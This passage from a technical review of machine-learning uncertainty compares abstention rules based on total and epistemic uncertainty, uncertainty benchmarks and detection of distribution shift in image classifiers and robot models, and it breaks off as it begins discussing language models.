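Under Chow's classic 1970 rule, a predictor abstains whenever its expected loss from answering is higher than ε, the fixed loss for abstaining. For example, if a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the predictor should answer only when its leading diagnosis has a probability of at least 80%. Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known. A learner with only a posterior can instead use the expected loss of the model average, which is the total uncertainty.

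In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) replace the loss with the regret. Their rule abstains when epistemic uncertainty exceeds δ, the penalty for abstaining. They prove that this rule minimises the expected regret on answered inputs plus the penalty for abstaining on the rest.

Which rule is better depends on what happens after the predictor abstains. An investor who declines a trade avoids the whole loss, so the fixed cost in Chow's rule makes sense. But suppose a clinic sends rejected cases to an expert who knows the true probabilities. The expert charges δ and still suffers the loss due to chance, A. The predictor's own expected loss is A + E, where E is the regret. Sending the case is worthwhile if A + E > δ + A, that is, if E > δ. A cancels because the expert can't reduce it. Real experts don't know the true probabilities either, so most clinics fall between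 these two cases.

Abstaining based on total uncertainty and abstaining based on epistemic uncertainty can lead to different decisions. In a numerical prediction example by Franc and Paplham, the average outcome is a straight-line function of the input, and the noise variance rises from 0.1 at an input of −8 to 2.66 at zero. The learner has ten training examples, nearly all with inputs between −2 and 2. These examples determine the average outcome at zero fairly well, so the expected regret there under squared loss is about 0.3. A rule that abstains when total uncertainty exceeds 2 rejects this input because of the noise alone, while a rule that abstains when epistemic uncertainty exceeds 1 accepts it. At −8 the noise is small, but a line fitted to ten noisy points around zero is unreliable that far away.

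### A weighted sum of the two uncertainties

Many users care about both losses. A hospital might set one limit on the average loss of the answered cases and another on their average regret, and then want the system to answer as many cases as possible. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that the best rule accepts an input when

(1 − λ) × A + λ × E ≤ τ

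Here A is the true aleatoric uncertainty, the loss of the best possible predictor at that input, and E is the regret of the predictor in use. The limits determine the threshold τ and the weight λ, which always lies between ½ and 1. The rule ranks inputs by total uncertainty when λ = ½, as Chow's rule does, and by epistemic uncertainty alone when λ = 1.

The proof puts a price on each limit. Accepting an input adds one answered case, uses up A + E of the allowance for loss and uses up E of the allowance for regret. If the prices of the two allowances are a and b, the input is worth accepting when

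a × (A + E) + b × E ≤ 1

Collecting terms gives A a weight of a and E a weight of a + b. If a and b are equal, E counts twice as much as A and λ is ⅔. Epistemic uncertainty never gets the smaller weight, because regret counts toward both limits. The true aleatoric uncertainty alone is therefore the right score for these goals only if it ranks the inputs in the same order as the weighted sum. The argument so far treats the limits as totals, but Paplhám and colleagues show that limits on averages lead to the same form. They assume that ties between scores have probability zero, which fails for zero-one loss because the regret is then zero on many inputs.

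In their example, the two ends of the family reject different photographs. For the first photograph, the true probabilities are ½ for cat and ½ for dog, and the classifier predicts both correctly. For the second, the true probability of cat is 1, but the classifier predicts 0.55.

| | Aleatoric | Epistemic (regret) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Second photograph | 0 | 0.598 | 0.598 |

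If we can reject only one photograph, we reject the first when ranking by total uncertainty and the second when ranking by epistemic uncertainty. The order switches at λ = 0.54, so caring slightly more about regret is enough to change the decision here.

### The risk–coverage curve

The theorem uses the true values of A and E, but a real system only has estimates. To test an estimate, researchers sort the test inputs by it and let the predictor answer a growing share of them, starting with the least uncertain. The share answered is the coverage, and the average loss on the answered inputs is the risk. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, and a smaller area under it means a better estimate. If researchers plot accuracy instead of risk, a larger area is better.

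For example, suppose four inputs have expected losses of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. In the best order, the risk is 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 as coverage grows, with an average of 0.0875. A random order has an expected risk of 0.2 throughout. A score that swaps the last two inputs gives an average risk of 0.1125, which is 22% of the way from the best order to a random one. Paplhám and colleagues report this fraction as a normalised area, where 0 is the best possible order and 1 is random. They draw the same curve for regret.

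Many papers test epistemic uncertainty on the ordinary risk curve. Hofman and colleagues proved that total uncertainty is the right criterion for that task, so they call testing epistemic measures on it somewhat questionable.

### Small gaps between measures

Schweighofer and colleagues tested whether the best measure depends on which model makes the prediction. They trained ensembles of ten networks on each of four image collections. They predicted with one fixed network, the average of all ten, or a network drawn at random for each image. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve in percent, for coverages from 50% to 100%. The standard deviation between runs was mostly between 0.05 and 0.11 points.

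| Score used to reject images | One network predicts | Average predicts | Random network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty of the one network | 88.23 | 89.17 | 87.73 |
| The same plus that network's entropy | 88.24 | 89.46 | 87.96 |
| That network's entropy alone | 87.50 | 89.20 | 87.61 |
| Mutual information | 88.12 | 90.07 | 88.75 |
| Expected pairwise KL divergence | 87.85 | 89.78 | 88.48 |
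| Entropy of the average | 88.12 | 90.23 | 88.79 |
| The same plus reverse mutual information | 88.22 | 90.30 | 88.90 |
| Random order | 79.67 | 83.02 | 80.53 |

The two scores built around a single network rank highest when that network makes the predictions, while the total uncertainty in the second-to-last row ranks highest when predictions are averaged across networks. The same scores also ranked highest at telling wrong answers from right ones.

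But matching the score to the predictor matters mainly when the average predicts, where a score tied to one network does about a point worse. When one network predicts, its own epistemic uncertainty beats mutual information by only 0.11 points, about as much as results vary between runs, and the ensemble's total uncertainty is 0.02 points behind the best score. A user who isn't sure which score to use would therefore lose little by using the ensemble's total uncertainty in both cases.

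The choice of measure matters less than whether to use one at all and whether to predict with the ensemble's average or a single network. Any of these scores is at least six points better than a random order. Predicting with the average adds about two points over predicting with one network, if each uses its best score.

Wang and colleagues also found small differences when they applied several measures to the same predictions. On CIFAR-10, averaged over six kinds of ensemble and Bayesian network, the area was 98.07% for mutual information, 98.15% for a variance measure, and 98.23% for a measure based on the distance from each prediction to a central one. Statistical tests consistently favoured the distance measure, but a difference of 0.16 points would rarely matter to a user. Wang and colleagues note that different scores often reject nearly the same images, and that the networks were already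 so accurate that rejecting images could not improve them much.

Using the benchmark in their software library, *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that a single ordinary network was highly competitive at deciding when to abstain on ImageNet. Evidential networks, which are also single networks but output a distribution over class probabilities, did consistently worse. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) suggests a reason. On ImageNet, evidential networks were considerably better than other methods at detecting their own errors, but they made more errors to begin with, so they had no advantage when allowed to abstain.

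### A benchmark that measures regret

Ordinary test sets can't be used to measure regret, because they have one label per image and regret depends on the true probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used images that many people had labelled. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. If 45 of 50 people say "cat" and 5 say "dog", the reference probability of "cat" is 0.9. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 then has a regret of 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under Brier loss, but zero under zero-one loss, because it still picks the most common answer.

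They tested fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H and on photographs of faces labeled with people's guesses of each person's age. They also used eight smaller image collections, together called DCIC, with subjects such as plankton and tree species. They trained 1,050 networks, not counting the thousands they retrained for active learning.

The next table shows results for six of the methods on CIFAR-10H, with each method's rank among the fourteen in brackets. For every method, the score is its epistemic estimate under log loss. SWAG fits a bell curve to parameter settings saved while training continues. The regret and risk columns give normalised areas, where lower is better. The last column gives the average accuracy of networks trained on the examples selected using the score.

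| Method | Regret | Risk | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.153 (1) | 0.058 (1) | 80.7% (3) |
| SWAG | 0.246 (2) | 0.288 (2) | 79.8% (4) |
| Variational inference | 0.375 (4) | 0.380 (3) | 62.3% (14) |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.476 (7) | 0.506 (8) | 77.5% (8) |
| Ensemble of five | 0.478 (8) | 0.495 (7) | 83.1% (1) |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.540 (10) | 0.573 (10) | 78.6% (5) |

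The rankings by regret and by risk are almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The ranking by active learning correlates only weakly with either, at 0.18 with regret and 0.27 with risk. Unstable rankings don't explain these weak correlations, since two training runs with different random starts gave regret rankings that correlated at 0.93.

The evidential network's first place reflects only how well its score orders the inputs, because the normalised area does not measure the quality of the predictions. Without normalisation, the evidential network has the largest regret of all fourteen methods, averaging 0.814 nats over all levels of coverage, compared with 0.136 for the ensemble. A user would be far better off with the ensemble, even though its score orders the inputs less well. The evidential network also drops from first to thirteenth in the regret ranking under Brier loss.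 The regret rankings under the three losses correlated with one another at only 0.25 to 0.44.

In the detailed results on these photographs, for thirteen of the fourteen methods, the aleatoric estimate was better than the epistemic estimate at finding inputs with high regret, though often only slightly. For the ensemble, the normalised areas were 0.450 and 0.478. The pattern is awkward for epistemic measures, because inputs with high regret are those where the network had the most to learn.

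### Why regret and risk agree so often

On CIFAR-10H, 69% of the typical method's true loss was regret, and ranking the photographs by true loss or by regret gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Any score that is good at finding photographs where one is high will therefore be good at finding those where the other is high. The agreement between the two rankings depends on these photographs and networks, so it needn't hold elsewhere.

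Part of the regret comes from training with one label per image, which makes networks overconfident about ambiguous photographs. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. If everyone agrees that the photograph shows a cat, the regret is 0.010 nats. If people split evenly between cat and dog, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.693 nats and the regret is 1.614 nats. For such a network, the most ambiguous photographs also have the most regret, which probably explains why aleatoric estimates were so good at identifying photographs with high regret.

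Paplhám and colleagues could test this on the DCIC collections, where the training images also had several labels. They excluded three collections from their summary because the regret rankings were unstable. On the other five, training on the full set of labels instead of one label per image lowered regret's median share of the true loss from 59% to 37%, and the median correlation between loss and regret from 0.95 to 0.76. With the full labels, the rankings of methods by regret and by risk correlated at only 0.25 on one collection of tree photographs, although the regret ranking was stable.

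The reference probabilities also have weaknesses. Fifty people are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.01, a difference that can greatly affect log loss. Their disagreement also reflects how well people recognise small, blurry photographs, so a network that recognises them better would appear to have regret. Paplhám and colleagues add that the regret they measure includes errors from a limited model class and from imperfect training, which a posterior over that class doesn't cover.

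### Active learning rewards something else

Although epistemic uncertainty can be interpreted as expected regret, high regret was a poor guide to which inputs to label when Paplhám and colleagues tested it. They could select images by the network's true regret because they knew the reference probabilities for every image in the DCIC pools. When each image came with its full set of labels, this gave about the same accuracy as choosing at random. With one label per image, it did worse than random in every run on six of seven collections. Standard scores from the same network, such as its entropy, beat the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

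Regret describes the current model at a single input, while the value of a label depends on how much it improves the retrained model on all inputs. A photograph that resembles no others may have high regret, but training on its label does little to improve the network's predictions on other photographs. The ideal score for choosing a single image to label is the expected fall in average regret after retraining, but computing it would require retraining the network for every possible label of every candidate image.

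On the face photographs, using true regret to decide when to abstain beat abstaining at random for all fourteen methods when each face came with all its age guesses. Ten of the methods did even better with their own estimates of epistemic or total uncertainty.

A method can also do well in active learning without good uncertainty estimates. Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of choosing CIFAR-10 images for the same type of network. Accuracy correlated at 0.76 with low average regret in the retrained networks, but at only 0.17 with how well the epistemic estimate ranked that regret. The comparison modestly supported Hofman and colleagues' earlier finding that zero-one loss suits active learning. Nine methods gave different results depending on whether the epistemic score used zero-one loss or log loss, and seven of them did better with zero-one loss, usually by less than a point.

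Schweighofer and colleagues also had trouble using epistemic scores to choose which images to label in active learning. On handwritten digits, they started with 20 labelled images and added five at a time, using ensembles of five networks. The entropy of the average prediction did as well as mutual information, and random choice did better than every measure until there were about 100 labels. On pictures of clothes, they started with 1,000 labels, and all the epistemic measures did worse than total or aleatoric uncertainty. After about 1,500 labels, the epistemic measures also did slightly worse than random choice. A score's success or failure in active learning is therefore weak evidence about whether it can help a user decide when to distrust a prediction.

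### Can methods separate the two uncertainties?

Choosing λ freely requires separate estimates of A and E, which Mucsányi and colleagues argue current methods don't provide. For twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, they split the entropy of the average prediction into mean entropy and mutual information. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. If ranking the images by either part gives the same order, the second part adds nothing to a decision about which images to reject.

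Mucsányi and colleagues accept that some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer training examples of the kinds of image people find ambiguous. To estimate how much, they correlated the disagreement between human labellers with the networks' epistemic estimates and found values of at most 0.45. They attribute the rest of the correlation to the decomposition formulas.

Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can be strongly correlated too. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the aleatoric uncertainty and the regret, both calculated from the human labels, was 0.87. This is better evidence about the true correlation than the figure of 0.45, which comes from a different dataset and relies on a network's estimate of one of the two quantities. Errors in that estimate would tend to lower the correlation. However, the networks behind the 0.87 were trained on only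 one label per image. After training on the full set of labels, the true correlation was lower on all eight DCIC collections, with a maximum of 0.62.

The correlation between a method's two estimates therefore doesn't show on its own whether the method works. On CIFAR-10H, the ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.77, lower than that of the true quantities, while the evidential network's had a correlation of 0.999. Mucsányi and colleagues point to a promising pair of scores with a correlation of only 0.15. One is an ordinary network's uncertainty, and the other measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. But on familiar images, the second score did not separate right answers from wrong ones, and a score with no information about a set of images won't correlate with anything on them.

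Another approach is to train the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each its own parameters, and trains the epistemic estimate to predict avoidable errors and the aleatoric estimate to predict lasting ambiguity in the labels. This greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates on five datasets without making the predictions worse. More convincingly, the aleatoric estimate followed disagreement between human labellers, and the epistemic estimate was more sensitive to errors and to the amount of data.

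A more direct test is whether two estimates lead to better decisions than one. For each method, Paplhám and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of its two estimates that came closest to the best possible trade-offs between coverage, risk and regret. They measured the remaining gap on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is a random order. On most of their collections, risk and regret rank the images so similarly that even perfect separate estimates could hardly help. On the two where the rankings clearly differ, the best weighted sum had a gap of 0.40 and 0.28 for the typical method, only 4% and 9% smaller than the gap of the method's best single score. Even these results are optimistic, because the weights were tuned on the test images. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore seem to be right that current methods barely separate the two uncertainties, although the correlations they relied on don't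 prove it.

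## Detecting failure when the data change

The abstention tests used inputs from the same source as the training data. Users need a warning most under distribution shift, when accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to accuracy in use. The hope that epistemic uncertainty will provide this warning rests on four claims:

1. When the world changes, the predictor's inputs become unfamiliar.
2. On unfamiliar inputs, the training data leave plausible models free to disagree.
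3. The models that we sample show this disagreement.
4. Where the sampled models disagree, the prediction in use is likely to be wrong.

Raising an alarm when epistemic uncertainty is high requires only the last claim. Concluding from low uncertainty that the data have not changed requires the other three, because that inference holds only if every change makes the models disagree.

We have already seen exceptions. Models drawn from a periodic prior agree far from the data, and ensembles of large networks can agree even when trained on few examples. Models can also disagree because of arbitrary features of the prior, as with the random weights on corner pixels in Izmailov and colleagues' networks.

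Experiments also differ in whether they test the detection of unfamiliar inputs or of wrong predictions. These don't always coincide, because a classifier trained on daylight photographs of cats and dogs may recognise a dog at night but may mistake a long-haired dog for a cat in daylight.

### Calibration on distorted photographs

The first large comparisons looked at calibration. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. If a classifier is 90% confident about a group of photographs but labels only 70% of them correctly, the gap for that group is 0.2. The table gives the median and upper quartile of this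 error across all the distorted versions. "Recalibrated" means the researchers adjusted the network's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network, recalibrated | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
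| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less reliable as the distortions grew stronger. Recalibration worked well for mild distortions but much less well for severe ones, where the ensemble had the smallest errors. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensemble's advantage probably comes from combining several models rather than its total size. Five members gave most of the gain.

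These results are a good reason to predict with an average of models, but we learn less from them about disagreement between the models. The calibration of the average depends on total uncertainty, and a predictor can be well calibrated without distinguishing its right predictions from its wrong ones. A classifier that reports 70% confidence on every photograph is perfectly calibrated if it is right 70% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the 30% it gets wrong.

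Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on a mix of those ten kinds and 60 others. The classifiers had no labels for the new kinds, so every prediction for one of them was wrong. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

### Foreign images and corrupted images

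Using ensembles trained on the same four image collections as in their abstention tests, Schweighofer and colleagues measured how well total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty each distinguished familiar test images from those of four other collections. This gave 16 pairings. On average, total and aleatoric uncertainty both did better than epistemic uncertainty. An epistemic measure came first in only one pairing, in which networks trained on Tiny ImageNet had to detect that photographs of house numbers were unfamiliar.

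One reason may be that models can all be unsure about an unfamiliar input without disagreeing, as on input 1. Total uncertainty is high in that case too.

Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that the strong results for aleatoric uncertainty may also reflect low noise in these collections. If familiar images are nearly always clear, high uncertainty probably indicates an unfamiliar image. The score works less well when familiar images are ambiguous. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked at ImageNet photographs that contain several objects and so have several correct labels. Networks were unusually uncertain about these photographs, and scores based on that uncertainty distinguished them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

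Schweighofer and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 photographs and tested how well different uncertainty measures distinguished the corrupted versions from the clean ones. Epistemic measures did best at intermediate strengths of corruption. At the highest strength, all the measures did about equally well. This fits Kotelevskii and Panov's earlier results for blurred photographs.

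However, a corrupted photograph still has a correct label, and the classifier may well predict it. A high AUROC for detecting corruption therefore doesn't show that the score can detect wrong answers. A user who wants to catch errors would gain little from a score that flags every slightly blurred photograph.

### The best detector of unfamiliar inputs

If the aim is to recognise inputs from a new source, we can work out the ideal score. Let p_old(x) be the density of familiar inputs and p_new(x) the density of new ones. Flagging the inputs near x adds to the false alarms in proportion to p_old(x) and to the correct detections in proportion to p_new(x). To detect as many new inputs as possible for a given rate of false alarms, we should start with the inputs that offer the most detections per false alarm. The ideal score is therefore the likelihood ratio

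p_new(x) / p_old(x)

This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, and that it doesn't depend on the loss or the outcome probabilities. It doesn't depend on the predictor either, so the ideal score is the same however accurate the classifier is.

Li and colleagues give an example with a single input variable. Familiar inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, new inputs with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio of new to familiar inputs, exp(2x − 2), increases with x, so the best detector flags the largest values, with an AUROC of 0.921. A score that rises with distance from the centre of the training data, as epistemic uncertainty often does, gives −2 and 2 the same value and has an AUROC of 0.855.

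The difference is larger if the new inputs are also centred on 0 but have a standard deviation of 0.5. A hospital that sends only typical patients would produce data like this. The best detector now flags the inputs closest to the centre and has an AUROC of 0.705, while flagging those farthest from it gives 0.295, far worse than guessing. But a predictor trained on the familiar inputs should be most reliable near the centre, so an accurate measure of epistemic uncertainty would be low there and would fail this detection test.

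Additional familiar training examples narrow the posterior but do not change the likelihood ratio. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained on ImageNet. They kept its features fixed and added a new last layer, with an approximate posterior, to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training examples, the posterior narrowed, and detection of foreign images worsened until it was close to a single network's.

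They argue that epistemic uncertainty disappears with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. This is true when familiar data eventually determine all the parameters, as they can for a small last layer, but not in the two-region example, where familiar data never determine the hidden bit.

Methods also rank differently on the two tasks. Paplhám and colleagues ranked their fourteen methods by how well their epistemic estimates found foreign images, and again by how well they found familiar images with high regret. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two was 0.18 when the foreign images resembled the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different. The correlations were higher for the photographs of faces, at 0.64 and 0.47. The low figures don't seem to be due to chance, since the rankings for similar and very different foreign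 images had a correlation of 0.92. A method's success at finding foreign images is therefore weak evidence that it estimates regret well.

One could train a detector to find foreign inputs, but this requires guessing what they will look like. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice.

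Another approach, called outlier exposure, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a varied set of outside images. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this helped to detect most kinds of foreign image but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%. A network that gives low confidence to every unusual image is less able to recognise familiar objects in unusual conditions, such as a dog at night.

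### Red and white wine

Even when new data differ clearly from the training data, the best method can depend on how they differ. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* trained 17 methods on white wines and used their epistemic uncertainty to distinguish red wines from held-out white wines. It then repeated the comparison with red and white wines equally far from the training data, as measured by a distance that accounts for how the measurements vary together. The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods, with three reference scores at the bottom.

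| Score | All wines | Wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.979 | 0.485 |
| Variational latent Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Network with a Gaussian process as last layer | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Distance to the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Distance to the ten nearest training examples | 0.981 | 0.567 |
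| Classifier trained on both kinds of wine | 0.997 | 0.954 |

Before matching, simple distance did better than all 17 methods. Bayesian linear regression shows how little the test then requires. Its epistemic uncertainty at an input x is

xᵀ S x

where the matrix S depends on the training inputs and two settings chosen in advance. Once those settings are fixed, the training labels have no effect on the score. It is a kind of squared distance, and it matched the best of the more elaborate methods.

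Before matching, the ranking of methods closely resembled the one from the paper's main benchmark, which compares each method's estimates with the expected regret. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.89. For two rankings, 1 means identical and 0.5 means unrelated. After matching, W fell to between 0.49 and 0.64.

The ensemble now came first, because its members disagreed more on red wines than on white ones. This increase was justified, since the paper's reference calculation also gave the matched red wines higher epistemic uncertainty. The estimates of the two Gaussian process methods, which were the best in the main benchmark, hardly changed, but among white wines they followed the true epistemic uncertainty much more closely than the ensembles did. Someone who tested the methods on only one of these comparisons could easily choose the wrong method for the other.

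### Changes that the models do not register

Epistemic uncertainty cannot detect concept shift, in which the correct output for a given input changes, because EU(x) depends only on the input, the training data and the choice of models. When a new virus changes what a set of symptoms indicates, a diagnostic network's epistemic uncertainty for patients with those symptoms stays the same, even if many of its diagnoses are now wrong.

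Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a similar problem in robot world models, which predict what a robot's camera will see after each action. In their simulation, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A fixed, pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the numbers for the next image. Khan and Šiljak trained three such predictors and measured how much their predictions differed. To measure the prediction error in pixels, they used a separate small model that estimated the block's position from the predicted numbers.

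They ran 200 simulations with and without each change, using the same starting positions and actions, and predicted one step at a time from the last three real images. The table shows the factor by which each quantity changed. "Surprise" is the difference between the predicted numbers and those of the image that followed.

| Change | Error in the block's position | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
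| The floor becomes slippery | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block rises | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Something shoves the block by 80 pixels | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

The figures for the shove were measured at the moment it happened, before it could appear in the predictors' input. Two steps later, when the displaced block was visible in their input, disagreement was 26% lower than without the shove. The largest increase in disagreement, 13%, came from a change in lighting, which does not affect how the block moves.

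Khan and Šiljak attribute this pattern to the type of shift. Different lighting is a covariate shift, because it changes the images but not the physics. Changed friction is mostly a concept shift, because the same image and action now lead to a different result. This distinction explains why disagreement did not clearly rise when friction changed, but not why it fell on the slippery floor. The block moved more there, and in other runs disagreement had increased with movement.

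The change in friction was partly visible, since the last three images showed how the block had been moving. A simple classifier distinguished sequences on the slippery floor from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77, using the same numbers the predictors received. To see whether the predictors used this motion, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier images with ones from a different run raised it by between 6% and 65%. The predictors therefore used what was in the earlier images but made little use of how the block had moved between them.

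The predictors could fit the training data well without using the block's motion. Friction was the same in every training run, and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current image and action nearly determined the next image. All three predictors learned to ignore the motion, so it could not make their predictions differ when it became important. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help unless its members used the block's motion.

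The experiment is limited to one simulated task and three predictors, which were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model. However, Khan and Šiljak got the same result when they repeated the tests of motion on the original model.

Disagreement was useful as long as the environment stayed the same. For predictions one step ahead, its rank correlation with the error in the block's position was 0.56, and it identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. The correlation fell to about 0.2 when the predictors ran 15 steps ahead using their own earlier predictions as input, which is how robots use them to plan.

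Medical images can cause a similar problem. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, trained networks to find prostate tumours in infrared images of tissue. The networks relied so heavily on the chemical information in each pixel's ten bands that they made little use of shapes. When the researchers averaged each image into a single spectrum and retrained the networks, test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

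Oh and colleagues then tested 11 epistemic scores, each based on the features, outputs or gradients of a single network. For each score, they removed the most uncertain images and measured the calibration of the predictions on the rest. All 11 scores worked less well for the infrared networks than for networks trained on ordinary photographs of stained tissue. They think this is probably because difficult cases differ in tissue structure, which the infrared networks hardly register. None of the 11 scores compared separately trained networks, but an ensemble whose members all ignored tissue structure would have the same weakness.

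Networks can also discard the information needed to detect an input from an unfamiliar class. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training never required it to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. Using a score based on distance in those features to distinguish dogs from the training classes gave an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

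### Predicting when a robot will fail

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether disagreement can predict failure. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and return movements for a robot. Training several of them is expensive, so Lee and Har made four copies of one model and added small random changes to some of the weights in each. All five models received the same input and used the same random noise to generate movements, but only the original controlled the robot. The uncertainty score was the variance between the five models' proposed movements, averaged over recent steps.

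They ran 6,000 simulated attempts under 12 shifts that moved objects or changed how the objects or the scene looked. They then took a real robot that had learned to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black cup. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones by the highest score during each attempt.

| Score | What it measures | Average over 12 shifts | Lowest to highest | Real robot |
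|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Variance between altered copies | 0.866 | 0.640 to 0.961 | 0.862 |
| Action entropy | Spread of hand positions from one model | 0.843 | 0.428 to 0.951 | 0.716 |
| Action sampling | Variance of movements from one model | 0.814 | 0.484 to 0.948 | 0.803 |
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliarity of internal features | 0.736 | 0.542 to 0.968 | 0.948 |
| Distance to clusters | Unfamiliarity of internal features | 0.625 | 0.362 to 0.948 | 0.822 |

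The clearest comparison is with action sampling, which uses the same variance but changes the random noise instead of the weights. The perturbation score was better under all 12 shifts, so comparing different models seems to add information. But action entropy, which relies on a single model, was better than the perturbation score under six shifts.

The two scores based on unfamiliarity were inconsistent in simulation because robots often succeed in unfamiliar scenes. Under one shift, which changed only how objects looked, 489 of 500 attempts succeeded, but a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would have raised an alarm on all 500. On the real robot, however, random network distillation was the best score, in a test of only 50 attempts, 20 of which failed. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity and failure may go together more closely in a single, simple task.

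The random changes are also a rough substitute for the posterior. Lee and Har do not weight the copies by how well they fit the training data, so the strength of the changes determines which models count as plausible. They used a strength of 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot. They chose the value for the real robot using 20 successful and 10 failed attempts with the green cup, on which the AUROC was 0.750 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.400 at 0.3. The method requires no further training, but choosing the strength this way required some recorded failures.

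These results don't conflict with those of Khan and Šiljak, because all 12 shifts changed something the camera could see and none changed only the physics.

### What a user can conclude from a high or a low value

If plausible models make different predictions, some of them must be wrong. High epistemic uncertainty is therefore a reason not to act on the predictor's output alone, even though that output may be correct.

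The share of such alarms that are correct depends on how common failures are. Under the shift with 489 successes and 11 failures, the perturbation score had a balanced accuracy of 0.905, which is the average of the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it did not flag. If both shares were 90.5%, it would flag about 10 failures and 46 successes, so fewer than one in five alarms would be correct. When Lee and Har moved the objects in a set of longer tasks, the robot failed in 445 of 500 attempts. The balanced accuracy there was only 0.665, but if both shares were 66.5%, about 94% of the alarms would be correct.

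Low disagreement is harder to interpret. Khan and Šiljak set an alarm threshold that disagreement exceeded in 5% of normal runs. On the slippery floor, disagreement exceeded it in only 2% of runs. If one run in ten takes place on a slippery floor, the lack of an alarm is almost no evidence about the floor, because it raises the probability that the floor is slippery only from 10% to 10.3%. An alarm should raise that probability, but it lowers it to 4.3%.

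Agreement between models is more reassuring if the user has checked that they respond to the change in the data. Khan and Šiljak recommend first checking whether a model uses the information that would reveal the change. For example, a pathology laboratory could rearrange the tissue structure in stored images and see whether the predictions change. If they don't, agreement between the models isn't evidence that the tissue structure in a new image is normal. With a batch of new inputs, the user can also run a test such as Detectron, which looks for disagreement that an ordinary ensemble misses.

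A user has to observe some outcomes to detect a change that affects only the outcomes. In the block experiment, surprise rose with the slippery floor, the higher friction and the shove, because it compares each prediction with what happened. A robot can calculate surprise only after it has moved, so it can slow down on a slippery floor but can't prevent the first slide.

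## Language models and reward models

A language model answers with a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The integral is hard to apply to such answers because there are far too many possible sequences to sum over, and many of them mean the same thing. There is also usually only one trained model, since training another would take the same enormous amount of computation. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that users often cannot access even that model's parameters.

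### From tokens to sentences

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these:

p(y | x, w) = p(y₁ | x, w) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, w) × …

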